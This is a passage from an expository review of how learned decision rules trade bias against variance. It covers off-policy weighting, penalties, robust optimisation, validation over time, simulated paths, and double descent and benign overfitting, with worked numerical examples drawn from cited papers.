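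Coverage gets worse as the number of actions grows. A website that chooses at random among 1,000 products gives each a probability of 0.001. If the new rule recommends a product with a success rate of one half, the inverse-probability estimate has an error of about 0.22 even with 10,000 records. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) reduces this problem with an outcome model that shares information between related actions, so the logging rule need not have tried every action. This lowers the variance but risks bias if the assumed relations between products are wrong. On data sets with up to a million actions, Aouali found that the main obstacle was optimisation error. Simpler objectives that were easier to optimise consistently produced better rules than objectives that estimated value more accurately.

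More stages also reduce coverage. If the logging rule matches a new treatment plan half the time at each of ten visits, only about one patient in 1,024 follows the plan throughout. That patient's weight is the product of ten weights of 2, or 1,024.

### A separate cap for each rule

Learners usually choose the cap by trying several values on held-out data. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) instead derives a formula that gives a different cap for each candidate rule. Its estimate is doubly robust where the weight is below the cap and relies on the outcome model alone where the weight is above it.

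The threshold minimises an upper bound on the mean squared error. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is

(share of customers above the threshold)² + (2/n) · (average squared weight below it) + 2/n,

where a customer's weight counts as zero if the recorded action differs from the rule's. The first term allows for bias and the second for variance. In the example of the rare action, all customers have the same weight of 100, so the threshold either keeps every correction or drops them all. The bound is about 1 without the corrections and 200/n with them, so it favours keeping them above 200 records.

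With the model that predicts 0.3, dropping the corrections would be better for up to about 720 records. The bound leads to using them too early because it is based on a model error as large as the whole range of rewards, which is five times the actual error here. The formula thus balances the worst possible bias against the variance, so a learner with a good outcome model might do better with a lower threshold.

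Liu and colleagues prove that the estimation error of the learned rule depends on this threshold and on the share of people whose weights exceed it, rather than on the largest weight in the data. They assume that the logging probabilities are known and never fall below some minimum, that rewards are bounded, and that the rule chooses the action with the highest linear score. They also assume that the computer finds the best such rule, although their algorithm guarantees only a local optimum.

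They simulated a problem with three treatments, two of which were rare in the records, using 400 to 1,000 records and 30 runs for each sample size. Their method came closest to the best rule, followed by doubly robust learning. Inverse-probability weighting did worst and didn't improve with more records.

They also used data from a randomised trial in which some of 4,715 farming households attended an intensive information session about weather insurance. The task was to learn which households to invite, given a profit of 100 RMB per policy sold and a cost of 15 RMB per session. On the half of the data held out for testing, the average profit per household was 46.71 RMB with their method, 46.12 with doubly robust learning and 38.87 with inverse-probability weighting.

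They give no margins of error for these figures. Since each household brings in either 100 RMB or nothing from a sale, an average over about 2,360 households has a standard error of at least 1 RMB. Some of this error cancels when two rules are tested on the same households, but the 0.59 RMB difference between the best two methods could still be due to chance. The randomised trial is also an easy test of the method, because it presumably gave few households a very small probability of either treatment.

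### Debiased policy learning

Doubly robust estimates correct the estimated value of a rule. In *Functional Natural Policy Gradients*, Bibaut, Zenati and colleagues (2026) apply a similar correction to the rule itself. They divide the records into three parts and learn an initial rule from the first. They use the second to estimate a path of rules that starts at the initial one and always moves in the direction that seems to raise the value fastest. They use the third only to decide how far along the path to go.

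This last step sets a single number, so it adds an error of only about 1/√n, however complex the class. The rest of the estimation error is bounded by products of the error in estimating the direction of improvement and the distance between the learned rule and the best one. With 10,000 records and both factors at 0.1, the product is 0.01, which equals 1/√n. A learner can therefore use a more complex class than the usual theory allows if the effects of actions are easy to estimate.

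The theorem assumes that any mixture of two rules in the class is also in the class, and that the best point on the path is not at either end. Bibaut and colleagues help ensure the second condition by adding a bonus for rules that choose their actions more randomly. The bonus introduces its own bias, which reduces value by at most λ · ln K, where K is the number of actions and λ is the strength of the bonus. With ten actions and λ = 0.01, this limit is 0.023. They present no experiments, so it is unclear how large a sample the method needs before the benefit of the correction exceeds the loss from splitting the data in three.

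In *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes*, Zhang, Luo and He (2026) consider a harder problem, in which the value of a rule depends on how many people a treatment benefits. Suppose 60% of patients recover with a treatment and 40% without it. The treatment may help 20% of patients and harm nobody, or it may help 60% and harm the other 40%. Even a perfect randomised trial can't distinguish these cases, because no record shows both outcomes for the same patient.

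Zhang and colleagues choose the rule with the smallest worst-case regret over all the possible shares. When the choice of rule is unrestricted and the decision depends on the share, that rule is to treat patients if the midpoint of the range, here 40%, is above a threshold set by the gains and losses. If the loss from treating someone who doesn't benefit equals the gain from treating someone who does, the threshold is 50%, so the rule is not to treat.

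To learn such a rule from data, they replace the abrupt maximum and minimum in the formulas for the range with smooth approximations, then add a correction for errors in the estimated probabilities. A closer approximation has less bias but can magnify the remaining estimation errors. More records would reduce both problems by making the recovery rates of 60% and 40% more precise, but they would not narrow the range of 20% to 60%.

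## Ways of accepting bias to reduce variance

Simple stocking rules, shorter planning horizons and capped weights all add some bias in return for lower variance. A learner can do the same by limiting how sharply a rule responds to observations, by changing what the rule is fitted to, or by ignoring old records. The best strength for the restriction depends on the amount of data, so most of these methods have a setting that the learner can loosen as records accumulate.

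### Penalties and early stopping

The overlearned production rule could make 2.12 when early orders were 0.31 and 1.14 when they were 0.32 only because production was free to fall by 0.98 while early orders rose by 0.01. If the producer lets production change by at most 4 units per unit of early orders, the two amounts can differ by at most 0.04, so the rule must miss the two demands by at least 0.47 on average. The best rule, 1 + 2Z₁, has a slope of 2, so a limit of 4 adds no bias. A limit of 1 would exclude it, and the best remaining rule, 1.5 + Z₁, has a regret of 0.083 however much data there is.

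Instead of setting a hard limit, the producer can minimise the in-sample loss plus a penalty, such as λ times the square of the slope. Suppose they fit a straight line to five records, and later orders stray 1 unit either way from their conditional mean. If the five levels of early orders have the same mean and variance as early orders in general, the least-squares slope has a variance of 2.4, and the penalty multiplies it by k = 1/(1 + 12λ). The part of the regret that comes from the slope is then

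4(1 − k)²/12 + 2.4k²/12,

where the first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance.

| λ | Slope multiplied by | Squared bias | Variance | Regret from the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.05 | 0.625 | 0.047 | 0.078 | 0.125 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.013 | 0.200 |

The best λ is the noise variance divided by n times the square of the true slope, which here is 1/(5 × 4) = 0.05. With 500 records it would be 0.0005, and the penalty would hardly matter. The producer doesn't know the true slope, so they would try several values of λ and compare the results on other records.

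Stopping training early has much the same effect as a penalty. Suppose training starts from a slope of zero, and each step closes 10% of the remaining distance to the least-squares slope. After nine steps the slope is 61% of the least-squares value and after ten it is 65%, close to the 62.5% that the best penalty gives. The bias is towards the starting rule, and it shrinks as training continues. In a network with many coefficients, early stopping only approximates a penalty, but the benefit can be large, as it was for Reppen and Soner's investor with 100 stocks.

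### An entropy penalty

Baros and colleagues use a penalty designed for very large networks with one hidden layer. Such a network combines the outputs of many simple functions, called neurons, each with its own few parameters. Baros and colleagues describe the network by the distribution of these parameters, and penalise the relative entropy (or Kullback–Leibler divergence) of this distribution from a fixed reference distribution. The relative entropy is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows as the learned one becomes more concentrated or moves away from the reference. A rule that jumps at individual records needs neurons with extreme and precisely tuned parameters, so its penalty is large. The researchers train a separate network for each stage, starting with the last.

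When the penalty has strength 1/s, their main theorem states that the learned rule's expected loss exceeds its in-sample loss by at most A·s/n on average, where A does not depend on the number of records or neurons. The proof replaces one training path with a fresh one. Each of the n training paths has a weight of only 1/n in the in-sample loss, and the penalty ensures a single best distribution that changes smoothly with the data. The replacement therefore changes the rule by order 1/n, so the rule does almost as well on a fresh path as on a training path.

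The penalty also adds bias, since it raises the in-sample loss by up to B/s, where B is the relative entropy of the best unpenalised rule. The total of the two errors,

A·s/n + B/s,

is lowest when s = √(Bn/A), where it equals 2√(AB/n). The learner should therefore reduce the penalty in proportion to 1/√n, and both errors then shrink at that rate. With 16 times as many records, the best penalty is a quarter as strong and the bound is a quarter as large.

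The bound on bias is less secure than the bound on the gap. It treats B as fixed, but the best unpenalised rule fits its records more closely as they accumulate, so its relative entropy may grow. It also treats the networks trained one stage at a time as the solution to the whole problem. Each network learns only from the situations that a reference rule chosen in advance reaches. If that rule never lets stock run out, for example, the later networks don't learn what to do with an empty shelf. Baros and colleagues acknowledge that the method may then fail to approach the best rule, even though its in-sample and out-of-sample losses stay close.

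They tested the method on Reppen and Soner's investment problem with ten stocks. Without the penalty, the gap between in-sample and out-of-sample utility was very large at every sample size and network width they tried. With ten records, they had to leave outliers of up to about 2²⁰⁰ off the plot. With a penalty of strength 1/2, the gap shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of records, starting from n = 8. The gap was similar for narrow and wide networks.

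This supports the theorem about the gap, but an investor who never trades also has no gap. Excluding the first period, the paper's formula gives a best possible expected utility of about 0.08 (the printed value is −0.9297), compared with 0 for staying out of the market. A strong penalty could therefore produce a very stable rule that earns almost nothing, and the experiment doesn't measure whether it does.

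Their other experiment gives some evidence about quality. A boat has 50 steps to reach a target and chooses its heading at each step, while a random wind pushes it sideways. The loss is the squared final distance from the target, plus a term that penalizes passing through a round obstacle. After training on 100 wind paths with a penalty of strength 1/200, the rule also steered the boat close to the target on 1,000 new paths. The boat went around the obstacle by following the wind.

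Without the penalty, the boat hit the obstacle on at least one fresh path, but the results were much less disastrous than for the investor. Baros and colleagues had stopped the training early, so the experiment compared two kinds of restriction. They expect longer training would have made the unpenalised rule worse. The experiment also suggests that their bound is far too pessimistic for long horizons. With 50 stages, the bound contains the average of a quantity raised to a power of up to 214.

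### Guarding the neighbourhood of each record

Bertsimas and colleagues restrict the rule by changing the records. In their example, a supplier pays $1 for each unit made early and $2 for each unit made late. If the supplier only minimises the average cost on past products, one optimal rule is to make exactly the recorded demand early when preorders match a recorded level, make nothing early at any other level, and never make anything late. A new product's preorders will almost certainly differ from all the recorded ones, so the supplier would make nothing and leave every customer waiting.

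Sample robust optimisation surrounds each recorded path with a neighbourhood of all paths within a distance ε. A rule's cost on a recorded path is its worst cost anywhere in that path's neighbourhood, and the learner minimises the average of these worst costs. The rule must also meet demand throughout every neighbourhood.

This prevents memorising because the supplier can't fit a separate amount to each past product when their preorders are close. Suppose two past products have preorders of 0.31 and 0.32 and total demand of 2.12 and 1.14, and ε is 0.05. Each product's neighbourhood contains a path with preorders of 0.315 and that product's original total demand. The supplier can't tell the products apart at 0.315, so it has to choose one early amount for both. The distances from that amount to 2.12 and 1.14 add up to at least 0.98, so under any rule the worst gap between early production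 and demand, averaged over the two products, is at least 0.49.

The radius shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d+1)), where d ≥ 2 is the number of quantities in a path. For the supplier, d is 2, and the radius could be 0.1 with 1,000 records and 0.01 with a million. If preorders are uniform between 0 and 1, a typical new product then has about 200 past products within the radius in the smaller sample and 20,000 in the larger one. Each amount therefore has to suit more records, even though the neighbourhoods are narrower. The radius shrinks very slowly on long horizons. With 52 weekly demands, halving it takes 2⁵³, or about nine million billion, times as many records.

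The neighbourhoods add bias because the learner treats the observations as if they might be slightly wrong. Consider the original producer with squared loss, unlimited data and a straight-line rule of slope b. One more early order raises demand by 1 and production by b, so moving both early and later orders by up to ε can widen the gap between them by ε(1 + |b − 1|). This increase is smallest at b = 1, so the learner favours slopes near 1. With a radius of ε = 0.1, the chosen slope falls from 2 to 1.25, for a regret of 0.047. With a radius of 0.05, it falls to 1.65, for a regret of 0.010.

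For the supplier, this bias disappears as the sample grows. Bertsimas and colleagues prove that the lowest robust cost converges to the true optimum if very high demand is rare enough and some optimal rule for early production is continuous. The proof allows any dependence between stages and doesn't restrict the class of rules.

Convergence can fail when a small change in demand forces a large change in the decision. Suppose a planner must order enough whole units to cover demand, and doesn't know that demand never exceeds 1. One unit is enough, but if demand close to 1 is common, some record's neighbourhood will extend beyond 1 at nearly every sample size, and the planner will have to order 2.

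Optimising over all rules is computationally too hard, so practical versions also restrict the class of rules. *Two-Stage Sample Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Shtern and Sturt, 2019) considers problems where a main decision is followed by a correction, and uses a separate linear rule for the correction in each neighbourhood. In an inventory network where some first decisions left no workable correction, the method avoided such decisions more reliably than plain empirical risk minimisation and had lower average costs than other robust methods. In a hospital scheduling problem, it only matched the best existing methods.

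They proved that this two-stage method converges to the optimum, but one of their conditions was hard to check. It requires a first decision for which linear corrections work near every corner of the set of possible outcomes. They suspected that their other conditions might already imply this one. In *When Is Two-Stage Sample Robust Optimization Asymptotically Optimal?*, Dai and Ho (2026) show that the other conditions do imply it whenever the set is simple, meaning that the number of edges meeting at each corner equals the number of dimensions. For every set that isn't simple, Dai and Ho construct a problem that meets the basic requirement that some correction always exists but violates the condition on linear corrections.

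If a shop knows only a minimum and a maximum demand for each product, the possible outcomes form a box, which is simple. If there are three products, each with demand between 0 and 1, and total demand is at most 2, the set isn't simple, because four edges rather than three meet at the corner where demand is 1, 1 and 0. Raising the limit to 2.01 makes it simple again. Dai and Ho also provide a fast test for sets that such a change can't make simple. The result concerns only what happens as the sample grows without limit, so it doesn't help choose a radius for a hundred records.

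### Fitting demand or fitting cost

A learner who predicts demand and then optimises can either make the predictions as accurate as possible or choose the prediction model whose decisions would have cost least on the records. The choice matters when the model is too simple to predict everything accurately.

Suppose a shop uses a single coefficient to predict how demand for two products responds to advertising. Each unit of advertising raises demand for product A by 1 unit and for product B by 3, so no single coefficient is right for both. The same squared error costs the shop nine times as much for A as for B. The data give a separate, unbiased estimate of each response, each with variance v. Least squares weights the two estimates equally, so its coefficient is 2 on average. Minimising cost gives 90% of the weight to A's estimate, so the coefficient is 1.2 on average.

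| Coefficient | Regret from bias | Regret from variance | Total, v = 0.5 | Total, v = 2 | Total, v = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits demand | 10 | 5v | 12.5 | 20 | 50 |
| Halfway between | 5.2 | 5.8v | 8.1 | 16.8 | 51.6 |
| Fits cost | 3.6 | 8.2v | 7.7 | 20 | 69.2 |

Fitting cost has less bias because it moves the unavoidable errors to the product where they matter less. It has more variance because it makes little use of the data on product B. Fitting cost is better when there is plenty of data, because v is then small. Fitting demand is better when there is little data, and a mixture of the two is better than either for amounts in between.

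Kao, Van Roy and Yan, in *Directed Regression*, propose such a mixture for problems with quadratic costs. Their example is an advertiser who has to decide how many customers to reach in each of many groups, and predicts the revenue from all the groups with one shared set of coefficients. They calculate both sets of coefficients and combine them, with weight λ on the set that fits cost. In a model where the regression leaves out some relevant features, they prove that the best weight is

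λ = 1 / (1 + σ²/(n·τ²)),

where σ² is the noise variance and τ² is the variance of the omitted features' coefficients. If σ² is 25 and τ² is 1, the weight is 0.29 for 10 records and 0.67 for 50. If the regression leaves nothing out, τ² is zero and the learner should simply fit the predictions. A learner rarely knows σ² and τ², so the method chooses λ by cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the data and tests the rule on it.

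In simulations where the model included 50 of the 60 relevant features and was fitted to 20 records, fitting demand and fitting cost each had a regret about 20% higher than the mixture's. Fitting demand matched the mixture when there were fewer records or when the model included all 60 features, and fitting cost matched it with 50 records. Neither method beat the mixture in any setting tested, but Kao and colleagues generated the data from linear models much like the one in their theorem, so the mixture may do less well on real problems.

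Elmachtoub and colleagues have since proved a stronger result for the case where the model is right. According to the summary in *Integrated Conditional Estimation-Optimization* (Qi, Grigas and Shen, 2021), separate prediction and optimisation then outperforms the integrated approach in the sense of stochastic dominance, which compares the whole distribution of results, not just the average. Hu and colleagues' route-finding experiments also supported the separate approach. A flexible but well-chosen prediction model may therefore help more than a new fitting target, if there is enough data to estimate it.

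### How much history to use

Old records reduce variance but add bias if conditions have changed. Suppose a shop's average demand rises by 1 unit each week, and weekly demand varies around it with a standard deviation of 10. The shop predicts next week's average demand from the mean of the last w weeks. The variance of this mean is 100/w. The weeks in it are (w + 1)/2 weeks old on average, so the prediction is too low by that many units. The mean squared error is therefore

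100/w + (w + 1)²/4.

| Weeks used (w) | Variance | Squared bias | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 4 | 37.3 |
| 6 | 16.7 | 12.3 | 28.9 |
| 12 | 8.3 | 42.3 | 50.6 |
| 52 | 1.9 | 702.3 | 704.2 |

The shop does best with six weeks. If the noise were twice as large, or the drift half as fast, nine weeks would be best. A shop that knew the rise was steady could fit a trend line to all 52 weeks and reduce the error to 7.9. But if demand levelled off, the trend line would keep predicting growth for some time.

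Schneider, Looser and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets*, study the same trade-off for hedging. A bank that has sold an option trades the underlying share to offset what it may owe the buyer, and deep hedging trains neural networks to choose the trades. The researchers give older price paths less weight instead of cutting off the history at a fixed date. If the weights are w₁, …, w_n and sum to 1, the effective number of paths is 1/(w₁² + … + w_n²). Six equal weights give 6, while weights that favour recent paths give less than the actual number of paths. Their bound on the error has one term that shrinks as the effective number grows and another that increases with the average age of the paths.

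They also add two kinds of robustness. One moves the training paths in directions that hurt the current rule, much like the neighbourhoods of Bertsimas and colleagues. The other gives more weight to paths on which the rule does badly. When both changes are small, the resulting worst-case loss is approximately

average loss + ε · (sensitivity of the loss to changes in the paths) + c·√t · (standard deviation of the loss across paths),

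where ε limits how far the paths can move, t limits how much the weights can change, and c is a constant. Robustness of this kind is therefore nearly the same as a penalty. The last term resembles the variance penalty that Swaminathan and Joachims use for logged data.

To test the method, they simulated a market whose average return and volatility changed steadily over eight periods. They trained on the first five periods, chose settings on the sixth and tested on the last two. The table shows the average loss in the worst cases in the final period, averaged over five runs.

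| Training | Equal weights | More weight on recent paths |
|---|---|---|
| No robustness | 8.99 | 8.71 |
| Reweighted paths | 8.13 | 7.92 |
| Moved paths | 7.81 | 7.77 |
| Both | 7.27 | 7.22 |

Robustness reduced the worst losses by up to 19%, while giving more weight to recent paths reduced them by at most 3%. With five runs and standard deviations of about 0.2 or more, the benefit of this weighting is uncertain, especially in the last row. The average loss was slightly higher with full robustness, at 4.58 instead of 4.53. This increase is small relative to the reduction in risk, but a bank that cared only about its average result would gain nothing from full robustness.

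### Holding out whole paths, in time order

All these methods have a setting that theory can't determine exactly, such as λ, the radius or the length of history. The learner usually chooses it by validation, training the rule with several values and keeping the value that does best on records outside the training data. In problems with several stages, how the learner separates these records from the training data matters.

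The learner should hold out whole paths, because the stages of a path have a lot in common. Suppose average weekly demand has a variance of 9 across products, and each product's demand varies around its own average from week to week with a variance of 1. A flexible rule identifies each product by its launch date and predicts its average demand in the training weeks. If the shop validates the rule on other weeks of the same products, the mean squared error is about 1. For a new product, the rule predicts the average of the product with the nearest launch date, and the error is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. Predicting the average across all products would give an error of only 9 + 1 = 10. Splitting paths between training and validation would therefore lead the shop to choose the rule that is worse for new products and to greatly underestimate its error.

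Overlapping paths, such as one-year paths that start on every trading day, cause the same problem. The investor has to leave out any training path that overlaps the validation period.

The validation paths should also come after the training paths, because the rule will be used on future data. If the shop with demand rising by 1 unit a week holds out single weeks at random and predicts each from the ten weeks on either side, the drift cancels out and the squared error is only 5. But when the shop predicts next week, it has no later weeks to use, and the mean of the last 20 weeks has a squared error of 115. Random validation would therefore favour a long history, although the best choice is six weeks.

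Validation reduces the data available for learning. An investor who holds out the last three of ten one-year paths has only seven to learn from, and three paths are hardly enough to distinguish between similar settings. Trying many settings also reintroduces the optimizer's curse, so a fair estimate of the final rule's loss requires another set of paths, as in the hedging experiment.

### Simulated paths

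If real paths are scarce, a learner can fit a statistical model to them and train the rule on paths simulated from that model. This almost removes the error caused by having few training paths, because the simulator can produce as many as the learner wants. The simulator's own errors remain, and the learner can't detect them by simulating more paths.

An investor can buy one stock, whose returns have a mean of 18% and a standard deviation of 44%. The investor knows the standard deviation but estimates the mean from ten past returns. If the estimate is off by x, the investor buys the wrong amount and loses x²/(2 × 0.44²) in certainty equivalent. The variance of the estimate is 0.44²/10, so the average loss is 1/20, or 5 cents out of the 8.4 cents that the best investment is worth. Training on a million simulated paths would not reduce this loss.

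The simulator can still be very useful. If it draws the second return independently of the first, a rule trained on enough simulated paths will learn to ignore the first return, whereas a flexible rule trained on the ten real paths could memorise them. But the simulator restricts the rule to patterns in its model, which adds bias if the real market has other patterns. For this reason, Baros and colleagues prefer to learn from real paths and avoid modelling the weather or the stock market at all. They add that realistic time series are hard to simulate, partly because the process that generates them seldom stays the same.

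Schneider and colleagues tested how much such changes matter for hedging. They fitted separate simulators to the prices of five large American stocks for training (2008–2019), validation (2020–2023) and testing (2024–2025). The hedged option's payoff depended on the average price over 30 steps. One training simulator used only the latest parameter estimates from 2008–2019. Another drew new parameters at every step of a path from all the estimates made during that period, so that the rule would learn to cope with uncertain parameters.

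Combining moved and reweighted paths reduced the risk on the test paths, relative to ordinary training, in six of ten comparisons (five stocks, each with two training simulators) and made no difference in three. The benefit was less consistent than in the artificial market, where conditions kept changing in the same direction. The training and validation years also had more severe price falls than the test years, which may have made extra caution less valuable.

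The test paths in this experiment came from the same type of simulator as the training paths, so the results show how well the rules perform when the parameters change, but they can't reveal an error in the form of the model. If real prices jump in a way that none of the simulators can reproduce, a rule could do well in all three periods and still fail in the market. Schneider and colleagues note that with enough real price paths, rules could be trained and tested without a simulator.

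## Rules flexible enough to fit every record exactly

In the bin example, the expected loss fell and then rose as the number of bins grew. With one bin per record, the in-sample loss was zero and the expected loss was twice the minimum. Statisticians say that a rule interpolates its training data when it fits every record exactly. Very large neural networks often do this and still predict well, although textbooks long treated interpolation as a sign that a rule would do badly on new data.

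### A second descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, trained models of increasing size to recognise handwritten digits. One type of model computes many randomly chosen wave-shaped functions of the image, called random Fourier features, and fits a coefficient to each. With 10,000 training images, the loss on fresh images fell at first, then rose to a sharp peak at 10,000 features, where the model had just enough coefficients to fit every training image exactly and its classifications were useless. With more features, the loss fell again, to below its earlier minimum. This pattern is called double descent. The size at which a model can first fit all its records is called the interpolation threshold.

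Beyond the threshold, many sets of coefficients fit the records exactly, so the learner needs a way to choose among them. Belkin and colleagues chose the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, called the minimum-norm solution. They attribute the second descent to larger models being able to represent more interpolating functions, including smoother ones. When they fitted a curve through ten points, the scaled size of the coefficients fell from 695 with 40 features to 159 with 4,000, and the curve became visibly smoother.

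Belkin and colleagues found a similar peak in a small neural network trained on 4,000 images, each showing one of ten digits. The peak came at about 40,000 parameters, one for each combination of image and possible digit. By the same calculation, a network trained on ImageNet, which has about a million images in a thousand categories, would need about a billion parameters to reach the peak. Many networks trained on ImageNet were smaller, and they considered the U-shaped curve the better guide for those networks.

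In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) traces the second descent to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989. Belkin and colleagues suggest that statisticians overlooked it because they usually worked with a small, fixed set of features or used penalties that flatten the peak.

### Why variance peaks and then falls

Suppose a learner has one record with one feature, x, and the outcome is a constant times x plus noise. To fit the record exactly, the learner estimates the constant as the outcome divided by x, so the error in the estimate is the noise divided by x. If x is 0.1, the error is ten times the noise. If x is a standard normal variable, the average squared error is infinite.

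When the learner has p independent standard normal features, the minimum-norm solution spreads the fit over all of them, and the variance of a new prediction is σ²/(p − 2) for p above 2, where σ² is the noise variance. With 12 features, this is a tenth of the noise variance. The 12 features are very unlikely to all be close to zero, so the learner rarely needs a huge coefficient to fit the record.

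*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) derives the corresponding formulas for large samples. Let γ be the number of features divided by the number of records, and r² the sum of the squared true coefficients. If the features are independent and have variance 1, the squared bias and variance approach the following limits.

| | Squared bias | Variance |
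|---|---|---|
| Fewer features than records (γ < 1) | 0 | σ²γ/(1 − γ) |
| More features than records (γ > 1) | r²(1 − 1/γ) | σ²/(γ − 1) |

Just below γ = 1, some combination of the features hardly varies in the sample, so the learner has to estimate its effect from almost no information. Above γ = 1, the usual trade-off is reversed, and adding features lowers the variance and raises the bias. The variance falls because the minimum-norm coefficients get smaller. The bias grows because the records contain information about only n combinations of features, and the minimum-norm solution sets the effect of all the others to zero.

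Interpolation is unattractive in this model because regret is lowest with far fewer features than records, and a well-chosen penalty on the squared coefficients beats the minimum-norm solution at every size. Hastie and colleagues also describe a case in which interpolation does well. If all the features are noisy measurements of a few underlying quantities, each additional feature helps measure those quantities. Regret then keeps falling beyond the threshold, and in very large models the best penalty is zero.

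### When interpolation is harmless

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when a minimum-norm rule can fit noisy records exactly and still be nearly optimal. The noise must be spread over many directions that hardly matter for prediction.

The production problem illustrates this. Suppose the producer has 100 records and knows that average demand is 2, so only the effect of early orders remains to be estimated. The producer also includes quantities unrelated to demand, such as temperatures in distant cities, which are independent and normally distributed. Early orders are rescaled to have a variance of 1, and the variances of the unrelated quantities add up to 1 however many there are. The table gives approximate figures for this invented example.

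| Irrelevant quantities | In-sample loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.031 |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 90 | 0.02 | 2.8 |
| 110 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.030 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.005 |

With 10,000 irrelevant quantities, the rule matches the demand for every past product exactly, and its expected loss on new products is 0.255, close to the minimum of 0.25. It responds to early orders almost exactly as a fitted straight line would. It fits the random part of each past product's demand by making a tiny adjustment for each irrelevant quantity. A new product has different values for these quantities, so the adjustments nearly cancel out.

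In the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the features in different directions, from largest to smallest. Let k be the smallest number of leading directions after which the remaining variances add up to at least a constant times n times the largest of them. Let R be the square of the sum of the remaining variances, divided by the sum of their squares. If those variances are all equal, R is simply the number of remaining directions. The regret due to noise is then, up to constant factors,

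σ² · (k/n + n/R).

In the last row of the table, k is 1 and R is 10,000, which gives 0.25 × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.005.

The total variance of the features must also be small compared with the number of records. If each of the 10,000 irrelevant quantities had a variance of 1, the minimum-norm rule would fit the records almost entirely through them. The coefficient on early orders would shrink to about 1% of its true value, and the regret would be about 0.33, roughly the same as if the producer had ignored early orders.

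These conditions are quite restrictive. For a fixed, infinite set of directions, they hold only if the variances decline at just the right rate, although many more patterns work if the number of features grows faster than the number of records. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) adds that the answer can be very different for data that are not Gaussian, for example when the learner minimises the sum of the absolute coefficients instead of their squares. Even in the favourable example, the irrelevant quantities did a little harm, and the plain straight line still had about half the regret.

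### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Even with a million records, the producer with one bin per record would still have an expected loss of about 0.50, because each bin would contain only one product.

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by their expected loss as the sample grows. Under squared loss, overfitting is benign if the expected loss approaches the minimum, tempered if it approaches a higher finite value, and catastrophic if it grows without limit. The producer's bins and copying the nearest past product are both tempered. Joining neighbouring records with straight lines is also tempered, but its expected loss is lower, at about 0.42, because most predictions average the noise of two products. Fitting a single polynomial through all the records is catastrophic.

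Kernel regression predicts a new case's outcome from past records, weighted by their similarity to it. For some common kernels, interpolation raises the expected loss by about σ²/d in the limit, where σ² is the noise variance and d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, the excess is only about a tenth of the noise variance. The derivation uses approximations from statistical physics, but experiments matched it well.

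Mallinar and colleagues trained neural networks on images after giving some of them the wrong labels. As the training set grew, the error on new images settled above the minimum for networks trained until they interpolated, but approached the minimum for networks stopped early. Interpolation was therefore tempered on these moderately sized data sets. Early stopping made the result benign, but the networks no longer fit every record.

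*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) points out that benign and tempered interpolators memorise the same amount of noise. In the production problem, the random part of demand has two equally likely values, so recording it takes one bit per product. The rule with 100 bins and the rule with 10,000 irrelevant quantities both store 100 bits of noise, and they differ only in how much of that noise affects predictions for new products.

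### Does the trade-off survive?

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that some double descent curves combine two ways of enlarging a model. Belkin and colleagues had also found a second descent with decision trees, by first increasing the size of a single tree until it could grow no further and then averaging more and more full-sized trees. Curth and colleagues show that increasing the size of the trees produces the usual U-shaped or L-shaped curve, while adding trees only lowers the error. They could move or remove the peak by changing when they switched from growing trees to adding them.

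Linear regression changes in a similar way at the interpolation threshold. Each new feature adds a coefficient to estimate below the threshold, but above it the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to ordinary regression on n combinations of the features, and additional features only improve those combinations.

Curth and colleagues therefore replace the number of parameters with an effective number. In the methods they study, a prediction is a weighted sum of the recorded outcomes, with weights s₁, …, sₙ. The effective number of parameters is

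n · E[s₁² + … + sₙ²],

where the average is over new inputs. A rule that averages the k nearest records has n/k effective parameters, so copying one of 100 records uses 100. In the table of irrelevant quantities, the effective number is about 12 with either 10 or 1,000 irrelevant quantities, and about 2 with 10,000. When Curth and colleagues plotted the error against the effective number for trees, boosting and linear regression, the second descent folded back into a U-shaped curve.

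This is partly true by definition. For fixed weights, the variance equals σ² times the effective number of parameters divided by n, so variance must rise with the effective number. A learner also cannot know the effective number before fitting the model. Still, the result shows that the raw number of parameters was a poor measure of capacity in these cases. Curth and colleagues did not test whether the same explanation works for deep networks.

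Wilson agrees that counting parameters is misleading, but emphasises how the learner chooses among the rules in a large class. One of his examples is a degree-15 polynomial with a penalty that increases with the power of each term, so it uses high powers only when the data require them. Over three problems and a range of sample sizes, it did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial. Wilson calls "trade-off" a misnomer because such a model can have both low bias and low variance.

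He argues that long-established theory explains this. Give each rule a weight P(a) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. If the loss has a range of B, then with probability at least 1 − d, every rule satisfies

expected loss ≤ in-sample loss + B · √( (ln(1/P(a)) + ln(1/d)) / (2n) ).

This bound is tighter for rules with more weight, whereas the earlier bound for M rules is equally tight for all of them. A learner can give more weight to simple rules, for example 2^(−C) to a rule that takes C bits to describe. With 50,000 records, B = 1 and d = 0.05, a 1,000-bit rule has an expected loss at most 0.083 above its in-sample loss, however many complicated rules the class contains. Wilson cites a related bound that guarantees an error of at most 16.6% on a standard image set for a network with millions of parameters.

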